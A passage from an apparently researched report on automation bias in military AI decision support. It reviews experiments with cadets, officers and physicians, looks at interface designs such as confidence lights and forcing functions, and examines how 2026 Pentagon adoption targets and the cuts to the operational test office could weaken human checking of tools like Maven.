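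Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. In the first block, trust averaged 2.98 with good advice and 2.66 with poor advice, a small gap given how much the routes differed in quality. People whose mission began with poor advice later rejected more of the good advice, a pattern that an overall acceptance rate could easily have hidden.

Hartzler and colleagues therefore report several items on the list, including workload and how people behaved when the advice was good and when it was poor. But they measured success by survivors found and supplies delivered, and they had no group that worked without recommendations, so their results cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's decisions.

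## Whether training and interface design improve operators' judgement

A training course or a new display improves operators' judgement if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. The closest thing to a test of military training is an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers.

### The West Point experiment

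In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course by email to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same tasks in 2022, in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The 702 were the participants aged 25 or under with some university education.

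Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After most answers they received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

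In the five harder rounds, the picture could hide one of the three features completely, leaving participants unable to check the advice by eye. The main results therefore come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
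| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row look low because they appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The last row is a better guide because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. In both rows, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

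Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. But the count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the AI. Suppose 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers were right, as they were during practice. Of every 100 cadets who received correct advice, 77 would have had nothing to change. About 89 kept their first answer, so only about 12 would have rejected the advice, while 11 used it to correct a mistake. The public did worse during practice and probably had more mistakes to correct, so the almost identical totals could hide a real difference between the groups.

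### Did West Point's training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets did better partly because of their military education and their lessons on AI, but accept that they cannot prove it. All the cadets were already studying at West Point, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with, and the academy may simply admit people who are good at this sort of task.

The cadets were better than the public at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, where guessing would have scored 50. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system they have been told is well tested. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias in the public may therefore have been sensible deference by people who had just learned that they could not do the task.

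The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, because someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

The same analysis also casts doubt on the idea that lessons on AI explain the result. Cadets scored 0.53 out of 1 on knowledge of AI, and the public scored 0.27. But after controlling for group, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If the lessons were responsible, the better-informed people in each group should probably have done better.

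The two surveys were also three years apart, and many more people used AI by 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of people's first answers, but their experience of AI could still affect how they respond to its advice.

Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but their opinions differed. The public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans by a margin of 27 percentage points, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 7. Cadets were nevertheless more excited about AI and more likely to see benefits in it. An instructor who looked only at the average would have missed the cadets' doubts about accuracy, which are probably more relevant to catching errors than their enthusiasm.

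The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't alert them, and the cadets' advantage may not extend to these errors. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one of these, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Less experienced radiologists accepted more of the AI's false alarms, but radiologists at every level of experience made errors of omission about equally often.

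### A label that raised acceptance

The survey described each adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser, in 8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6 per cent. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Among the public, the label had almost no effect. (A summary table in the paper gives higher rates of switching for both groups, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the percentages.)

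The "well-tested" label made cadets more willing to switch, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign that cadets respond to good reasons for confidence. Listening more to a well-tested adviser would be sensible outside an experiment. But the researchers had set the label and the accuracy of the advice separately, so advice labelled "well-tested" was right no more often than the rest, and the label did not help cadets switch at the right moments.

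An armed force could make officers accept more advice by calling a tool well tested, whether or not it was. This follows from the design of Kahn and colleagues' study, although they do not draw the conclusion themselves. A more specific label would be harder to misuse. For example, an analyst looking at a town at dusk would have a reason to ignore the label "Right on 950 of 1,000 test images of open desert by day".

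### A little knowledge of AI

The popular idea that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much comes from the earlier experiment on 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They describe people at the bottom as averse to AI, those in the middle as too reliant on it and those at the top as relying on it appropriately.

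The curve does not quite support those descriptions, because it counts switches after right and wrong advice together. People at the top switched less often (16 per cent) than people at the bottom (20 per cent), so if the bottom group's rate shows aversion, it is hard to see why the top group's shows good judgement. The researchers would need to plot switches after right and wrong advice separately to establish good judgement.

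The participants also included very few experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly. By 2025, 14 per cent of the West Point cadets could do so.

The curve is still a reasonable warning that short awareness courses might take soldiers from knowing nothing to knowing just enough to be overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone, so their data cannot show what happens to a person who takes a course.

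Practice at the task itself had a clearer effect. Participants were about one percentage point less likely to change an answer after AI advice for each additional practice aircraft they had identified correctly. People who had seen that they were good at the task relied more on their own judgement, which is how calibration should work if their confidence is justified.

### What senior officers say they would trust

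Older officers might judge AI differently from cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled military technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control and effect on civilian deaths. Officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

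| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Control shared with people | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

The officers trusted better systems more. Civilian deaths affected their trust most, and it made no difference whether China or Russia had the same technology. These results contradict the idea that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

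However, the officers had been told how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill. The survey did not test whether they could tell when a particular recommendation was wrong, which operators have to do in practice. It measured what officers would want from a system before they trusted it, which is useful to people who write requirements but provides little evidence of how officers would use the system.

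The sample was also small and not representative of the US military, with usable answers from nearly 100 officers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. A later version of the survey reached almost 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. This is another reason not to assume that the West Point cadets' caution is typical of young soldiers.

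### Training in AI and training in the job

The most direct evidence on AI training comes from medicine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour programme on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice available to a randomly chosen group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians whose advice had no inserted errors.

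The physicians in the trial had received twenty hours of relevant training. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, lists the topics as the abilities of language models, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The physicians were still susceptible to bad advice afterwards. The training may have helped them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

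Evidence that knowledge of the job improves judgement is stronger than evidence that knowledge of AI does. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which 40 students evaluated loans with an AI's help. Students who also received information about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues found that, among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice. This is only a correlation, and people who choose such training may be more careful anyway.

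Expertise does not give complete protection. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study made the correct assessment this often:

| Experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test that used only good advice would have found no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the AI was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more than half the time. This suggests that a military analyst who can already recognise vehicles will use a recognition tool better than a novice who has taken a course on the tool. The result also fits Hawley's complaint that the Army trained Patriot crews with rote drills instead of hard cases.

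Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four had used experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others had paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Soldiers usually have a strong reason to get the answer right, but they may have much less time than the experts did.

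Reminding people of their responsibility seems to achieve little. In another experiment covered by Romeo and Conti's review, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to choose job candidates with an AI's help. Participants warned that the system could make errors checked its advice more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make more accurate decisions. Stressing that participants were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked.

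### Confidence displays

A confidence display can help operators decide which recommendations to check. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a warning light turns red for eight of the ten wrong recommendations and nine of the 90 right ones. An operator who checks only the 17 red cases can catch eight of the ten errors. The other two are among the 83 green cases, and the danger is that the operator will trust them because the light is green.

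Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. This second group scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning.

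This trial is some of the best evidence that a display can improve decisions when much of the advice is wrong. But the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the light together, so it is unclear which helped. The light also gave them new information, in effect a second opinion, because the researchers had derived it from the ratings of three AI models from different families. A military tool that rated only its own confidence would not provide a second opinion, and a second model trained on the same images might share the first one's mistakes. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in a system that passes its tests, so warnings had more chances to be useful.

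Telling people that an AI is uncertain may help less than making them think before they accept its advice. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first were better at preventing reliance on wrong advice than displays of uncertainty or explanations. Tatasciore and Loft tested feedback about trust with 160 students who managed simulated uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser. The students who received the feedback were no better at recognising wrong advice.

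### Explanations

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the triage experiment by Smith and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's reasons automatically, some had to press a button to see them, and some received none. People without explanations tended to trust the AI less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The experiment had no agreed right answers, so it could not show whether explanations improved anyone's judgement.

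Romeo and Conti found similar problems in studies where the right answer was known. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to encourage false diagnoses of disease, probably because radiologists neglected the areas that were not coloured. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. In other studies, simple explanations could be especially misleading when the AI was wrong, while complex ones overloaded people. Letting medical staff choose among four types of explanation did not help them detect errors either.

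Explanations can improve judgement when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

A targeting tool could apply the same principle. A heatmap over a vehicle shows the analyst which parts of the image influenced the software's result, but not whether the result was right. If the software instead marks the shape it identified as a gun barrel and shows a clear photograph of a real one beside it, the analyst can compare the two in a few seconds. This would not work for a claim such as "this building's pattern of visitors resembles a command post", which might take hours to check.

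After an experiment in which 30 people commanded simulated drones, Alami and colleagues suggested that people may rely on a system to save effort, even if they do not especially trust it. An overloaded operator needs fewer cases or a quicker way to check each one, and a longer explanation would add to the load.

### Showing past errors

Seeing a system fail makes people more careful, sometimes too careful. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations did not correct either first impression.

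This does not mean that instructors should hide failures, but a first lesson should probably mix them with successes.

A training course in which the system never fails can lead operators to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a reliable system get little practice at catching errors, but instructors can give them that practice by planting errors in exercises.

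Operators also need to see the errors of the particular system they will use. Duan and colleagues had 45 people work on reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI teammate. People tended to transfer the trust they had learned with one AI to another, which they rarely do with human colleagues. A soldier who has used a reliable map tool for a year may therefore start out trusting a new targeting tool without any evidence that it is reliable.

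It is less clear what should happen after an error in real use. Fike and colleagues suggest prompting operators to reflect on the error, but list this among the designs that researchers have yet to compare systematically.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Operators who commit to an answer before they see the system's are less likely to adopt its mistakes. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt with an AI's help. Those who saw its assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

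Operators who give their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer may cling to their mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues tested both orders with radiologists and cardiologists. Showing the AI's answer first made diagnoses more accurate overall, but it also increased the influence of wrong advice. When doctors answered first, some stuck to their initial judgement after the AI disagreed, and others became complacent after it agreed. Asking operators first is therefore most useful where they are good at the task, and could do harm where the machine is much better than they are.

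In the West Point survey, cadets always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They might have followed more of its wrong advice if the survey had shown them the AI's answer along with the aircraft. Maven shows its output first, highlighting possible targets for an analyst to review.

Even a tool that picks one building out of a whole city could show the analyst an unmarked image of the building to identify before displaying its own answer. The analyst would still know that the tool had chosen this building for some reason, so their judgement would not be fully independent of the tool's.

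### Enforced pauses

Asking operators for their own judgement first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance of a system's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three interface designs on 199 people replacing ingredients in meals. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. These groups relied significantly less on the AI when it was wrong than people who had simple explanations or uncertainty displays, and they performed about as well when it was right. A designer should look for both results, because the aim is for people to reject bad advice and still benefit from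 good advice.

Forcing functions do not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from forcing functions. A pause gives operators time to think, but they may not use it, and it helps little if they have nothing to check the advice against.

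Time pressure limits all these designs. Cao and colleagues gave 40 people either more or less time to decide after an AI made a suggestion, and those with less time stayed closer to it. Patriot crews had about a minute to decide whether to fire, so a ten-second delay would have used about a sixth of it. Pauses make more sense for strikes that a headquarters plans hours or days ahead, and a designer could limit them to cases where a mistake would be especially serious or a second source contradicts the AI.

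Users may prefer the interface that helps them less. Buçinca's participants preferred and trusted the simple displays, even though they accepted more of the AI's errors when using them, and found the forcing functions more demanding. An armed force that chose between the two based on which one soldiers liked or used more often could easily pick the one that made their decisions worse.

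## Whether adoption targets change what operators see and do

Since January 2026, the US defense department has been under orders to measure how much its people use AI. Such a measure would favour simple displays, which Buçinca's participants preferred, over the more demanding ones that helped them catch errors. Managers judged on usage may design software to win operators' agreement. The adoption targets and the deep cuts to an office that checks the department's tests are both public, but their effect on what operators see on screen is still an inference.

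### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the new AI strategy in a memorandum from the US defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He told senior leaders to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what people intend. If he meant that, he was willing to field systems that sometimes do something else. But he may have meant agreement among the department's many offices, in which case he was making an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

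The strategy ties funding to AI use. Hegseth ordered the chief digital and AI office to create measures of "AI system usage and mission impact", which would be the main basis for deciding which AI tools to fund and which to drop. Commanders also have a reason to use AI, because officials would review the funding of any exercise that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems.

| Subject | What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
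|---|---|---|
| AI models | Be able to deploy the latest commercial models | 30 days after public release |
| Seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network | Show a first version working with its users | Six months |
| The same projects | Report progress, with a focus on speed of deployment | Every month |
| Senior commanders and service chiefs | Name someone to lead the integration of AI | 30 days |
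| Models' objectivity | Set benchmarks to use when buying models | 90 days |

The 30-day limit constrains tests of people more than tests of software. Testers can run thousands of images through a new model in a day. To find out whether analysts still catch its mistakes, testers have to recruit ordinary analysts, give them realistic work and plant errors in it. If time runs short, they will probably drop the tests of analysts.

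Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", along with contracts, hiring and data sharing. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of the department's manual on operational tests of AI, which requires testers to check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour, because the manual is not a statute. Hegseth did not say which requirements the board should remove.

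The memorandum sets no target for how often operators catch a system's errors. "Mission impact" could include one, depending on how the office defines the term, and the strategy's classified annexes may go further. The benchmarks for objectivity cover the model's answers but not what people do with them.

### How many people use GenAI.mil and Maven

GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. When it opened in December 2025, a message from Hegseth called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. It is not primarily a decision-support system, but it shows that the department measures progress by adoption.

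The reported user counts are large but inconsistent. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described them as daily users. In September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that only about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, covers a claim made that same week of over 2 million users in a single week.

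A platform can't have had more users in one week than it has ever had, so these officials must have been counting different things, or one of them was wrong. The claim about daily use also looks doubtful. The U.S. Department of War says that over 1.6 million people used GenAI.mil in its first six months and wrote tens of millions of prompts. Even 100 million prompts would average about 62 per person, or one every three days.

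Some growth in use may involve no change in attitude. The department has moved GAMECHANGER, an older tool for searching its policies, into GenAI.mil. Someone who visits only to look up a regulation could now count as a user of the department's main AI platform.

The number of people using Maven, which does support decisions about targets, has also grown quickly. Mazol said that it rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps ordered units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The order will raise the number of accounts whether or not marines want them.

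Mazol attributes the growth to people wanting Maven once they see what it can do, which may be true of many of them. But Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the armed forces used for analysing data, according to the department's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Analysts whose old tools are gone may have to use Maven even if they doubt it. The doubling in users therefore doesn't show that trust rose or that anyone's judgement improved.

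### Fewer people to check the tests

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees whether US weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that took it from 94 staff to about 45. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the stated purpose was to remove functions that were redundant or not required by statute.

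GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. The drop from 94 staff to 45 raised the load from fewer than two programmes per person to nearly four, even if nobody does administrative work. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

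Other changes made the work harder. The department stopped work on a support contract, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and it left staff with fewer secure rooms for handling classified information. Staff also worried that the armed services might avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying equipment. In June 2026 the office was analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress.

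GAO's findings show that the department weakened an independent check on its systems by making these cuts. The department has since increased the pressure to field AI quickly. The adoption targets did not cause the cuts, which came seven months earlier. GAO's findings concern weapon programmes in general, and do not show that any AI tool entered service with a fault because of the cuts.

### From a target to a screen

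Counting active users doesn't directly reward operators for accepting Maven's suggestions, because an analyst who opens the system every morning and rejects every suggestion is still an active user.

A measure of mission impact might change what operators do. Cameron Stanley, who runs the department's AI office, said in September that Maven had helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. A total like this rises when an analyst wrongly accepts a target and a strike follows, but not when an analyst correctly rejects one.

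Targets for use can also indirectly increase agreement with the system. People tend to avoid software that makes extra work for them, and checking recommendations is extra work. A manager who has to report more users next month has a reason to remove anything that slows people down, including some of the steps that make them think before accepting a recommendation.

Palantir, which built Maven, also has an incentive, because it can probably earn more if use of the system continues to grow. In 2025 the department raised the limit on its Maven contract with the company to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Vincent reports that officials said they needed to meet growing demand. This incentive doesn't mean that Palantir's designers try to make analysts agree with Maven.

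If these pressures do reach the designers, they could affect several ordinary choices.

| Design choice | What an adoption goal tends to favour | What calibration favours |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The recommendation goes forward unless someone objects | Someone has to decide, unless delay would be more dangerous |
| Clicks | Quick acceptance | Equal effort to accept or reject, with an extra step before grave decisions |
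| Uncertainty | A clean label | A tested estimate of confidence, and a warning in unfamiliar conditions |
| Alerts | Whatever number keeps people using the system | A number based on the cost of each kind of error |
| Reasons for overriding | None, or a long form that discourages overrides | A short reason, with a sample of acceptances for comparison |
| Records | Log-ins, prompts and completed tasks | The advice, what the operator checked, the decision and the eventual truth |

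Defaults matter most when people run out of time. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and the analyst can review only 60 before a deadline. If the software treats silence as acceptance, the other 40 go forward without review, and on average four of them are wrong. If it holds those 40 back, on average 36 correct recommendations have to wait. Waiting does little harm when a strike is planned for next week, but it could be fatal when the recommendation is to intercept an incoming missile.

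Patriot's automatic mode shows how much a default can matter. But the Army used that mode because ballistic missiles are fast, so it isn't evidence that adoption targets produce such defaults.

The number of clicks needed to reject a target can have a similar effect. An analyst might be able to accept a target in five seconds but need a minute to reject one, because the software asks for a category and a written explanation. Rejecting ten targets would then take about nine minutes longer than accepting them. An analyst with a queue and mild doubts might accept a few anyway. This example is based on how busy people behave and does not describe Maven or any other known military display.

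Written reasons are useful, though. When soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps reported that weather was making an algorithm less accurate, the developers could improve it. A system that let soldiers reject its output without giving a reason would have been quicker to use but harder to improve. A designer could offer a short list of reasons, such as "wrong object" or "poor image", and occasionally ask analysts to explain an acceptance too, so that developers also learn why people agree with the tool.

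An adoption goal could lead managers either to show a tool's uncertainty or to hide it. A label that reads "military vehicle" looks more useful than one that reads "military vehicle, 60 per cent", and fewer people will check it against another source. But an analyst who finds that a confident label was wrong may stop using the tool altogether. A manager who has to show results every month has more reason to hide the uncertainty than one who reports every three years.

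Demand from users can also improve a display. In Dorton and Stanley's study, developers removed the raw data, and users got it back by demanding it. Nothing in the account suggests that an adoption target led to the removal, and a manager who wanted to keep those users would have had good reason to restore the data.

The alert threshold can make a usage measure seriously misleading. In an invented example, a tool scans 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them hostile, and its developers can choose between two thresholds.

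| | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 190 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
| Total alerts | 238 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 20% | 78% |
| Hostile vehicles missed | 2 | 15 |

If analysts judge every alert perfectly, they will accept 20 per cent of the alerts on the sensitive setting and 78 per cent on the selective one. A manager who reports the acceptance rate will prefer the selective setting, although it misses 15 hostile vehicles instead of two. A manager who reports how many alerts analysts open will prefer the sensitive setting, which also exposes 19 times as many harmless people to the risk of a mistake. Developers cannot learn from either measure which error is worse, because that depends on the task and is for a commander to decide.

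Military software is sometimes set to be very sensitive. In Dorton and Stanley's study, a tool that its designers had apparently made sensitive out of caution nearly led a junior user to create an unwarranted emergency.

Whether anyone can discover these effects later depends on what the software records. The public figures for GenAI.mil count people, prompts and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Software produces these counts automatically. To study calibration, investigators also need to know what the tool recommended and with what confidence, and what the operator looked at before deciding. Nobody can reconstruct this information after a bad strike if the software didn't save it at the time.

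The department promoted its adoption goal to employees directly. When GenAI.mil launched, it emailed them an invitation to try its version of Google's Gemini, the Air Force Personnel Center reports. But the email only encouraged people to open a chatbot, not to accept a particular answer, so it is very different from a targeting display that steers an analyst towards approval.

Better evidence would come from inside the programmes. A contract that paid a company for each active user would show that the incentive had reached the designers. Design records might show that a team tested two versions of a screen and kept the one that led operators to accept more recommendations. Testers could then plant errors in both versions to find out whether analysts caught fewer of them with the version the team kept.

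### Whether heavy use exposes faults sooner

A reasonable defence of Hegseth's strategy is that people find a tool's faults by using it. The memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators in days instead of years. The XVIII Airborne Corps improved Maven in much this way. A tool that stays in a laboratory until its developers think it is perfect may fail in ways that a soldier would have quickly noticed.

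The funding rule could also help. If soldiers abandon a bad tool, its usage falls and the department should stop paying for it, which would improve on the reviews Plummer complains about. The rule works well against tools that are slow or plainly wrong, but it would not remove one that was pleasant to use and wrong in ways its users couldn't see.

The benefit of heavy use depends on how many errors people notice. Suppose a tool makes a grave mistake once in 1,000 recommendations, and operators notice one such mistake in ten. In a small trial of 1,000 recommendations a month, they would notice the first mistake after about ten months on average. If the whole force received 100,000 recommendations a month, operators would notice one about every three days.

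That is much sooner, but in both cases the tool would have made about ten grave mistakes by then. If the developers then need a month to correct the fault, the tool would make about one more mistake in the small trial and about 100 more across the force. The first discovery would come after fewer mistakes only if operators got better at noticing them. If they noticed half, the average would fall from ten to two.

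The argument for heavy use is therefore strongest in exercises and simulations, where mistakes do little harm and the organisers know the right answers. One of Hegseth's seven leading projects is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and it could give operators thousands of practice cases before anyone's life depends on the result. The argument is weaker in combat, where an unnoticed mistake may lead to a strike on the wrong building, but it still has some force if the alternative is a slower or less accurate method.

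Wide access can also help people check an AI's answers. GenAI.mil now offers chatbots from three companies, and the Air Force Personnel Center points out that users can get a second and third opinion. The models may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar data, but if their answers differ, the user has a reason to look further.

The officials in charge also do not want AI used for everything. Stanley told a conference in September that "AI is getting put into everything" and found this frightening, mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity. He wanted models that were "fit for purpose", Harper reports. Although this concern is not about operators' judgement, it gives the department a reason to ask where a tool is useful before counting how many people have opened it.

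### Safeguards against the pressure to adopt

The most important safeguard is to keep the people who measure trust separate from those who sell or field the system. The department's AI office now runs both GenAI.mil and Maven, and Hegseth also made it responsible for the measures of their success. Even honest staff may choose the measures that are easiest to improve.

Plummer proposes a "trust arbiter" who could hold back a programme until operators had confidence in it, and would give the job to the chief digital and AI officer. But since January 2026 that officer has had to deliver rapid adoption, and so would have to delay the same programmes on which superiors were judging the office. The operational test office would be a better choice because it does not field the systems it assesses, but it would need more staff and more AI expertise.

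Independent testers also need records of how people use a system. The company that runs the system often holds these records, so the contract should give testers direct access to them. Testers should be able to publish unfavourable results, with secret details removed, without permission from the company or the programme manager.

A second measure would be to report use and errors together. The deputy secretary already receives monthly reports on the leading AI projects. A report that listed 100,000 users for a system could also give the share of planted errors that a sample of those users caught. Managers could then no longer improve the report simply by getting people to click faster.

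Testers could do this without missing the 30-day deadline for new models. If 40 ordinary analysts spent a day with each new version, and each analyst saw 25 planted errors among many more correct recommendations, they would have 1,000 chances in total to catch an error. A test of this size should reveal a drop from 60 per cent of errors caught with the old version to 50 per cent with the new one. The department could then delay the release, correct the display or limit the new version to tasks where errors do little harm. Because a manager with a deadline will find reasons to excuse a bad result, the department would have to set the acceptable drop in advance.

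To learn whether a tool improves decisions, researchers must compare teams that use it with teams that don't, but Hegseth's funding review gives commanders a reason to avoid exercises without AI. Commanders could satisfy the review and still allow the comparison by giving the tool to half the teams and rotating it, so that every unit also practises working without it.

The Barrier Removal Board could waive any of these rules that existed only in a department manual. Congress could protect the independent measurements by requiring them in the annual defence authorisation law. A badly designed statute is slower to fix than a manual, so it would make sense for Congress to leave the details of each test to the testers.

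Someone must also have the authority to act on the results, and people outside the programme need to know who that is. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the department would not confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source said that the director appointed that summer had left and that several other senior posts were empty. The AI office, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two top officials on its website. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, told Vincent that the leadership of a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". An analyst who thinks one of Maven's default settings is dangerous can still report it up the chain of command, but Congress and the public do not know who would decide whether to change it.

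## What wartime use in Gaza and Iran shows

Outsiders cannot see whether adoption targets have changed Maven's displays, but they know more about what can go wrong when armed forces use such software in war. Three cases have received the most attention: Israel's use of Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza, the American missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and a false intelligence report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. It is not clear that AI contributed to the mistake in Minab.

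### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

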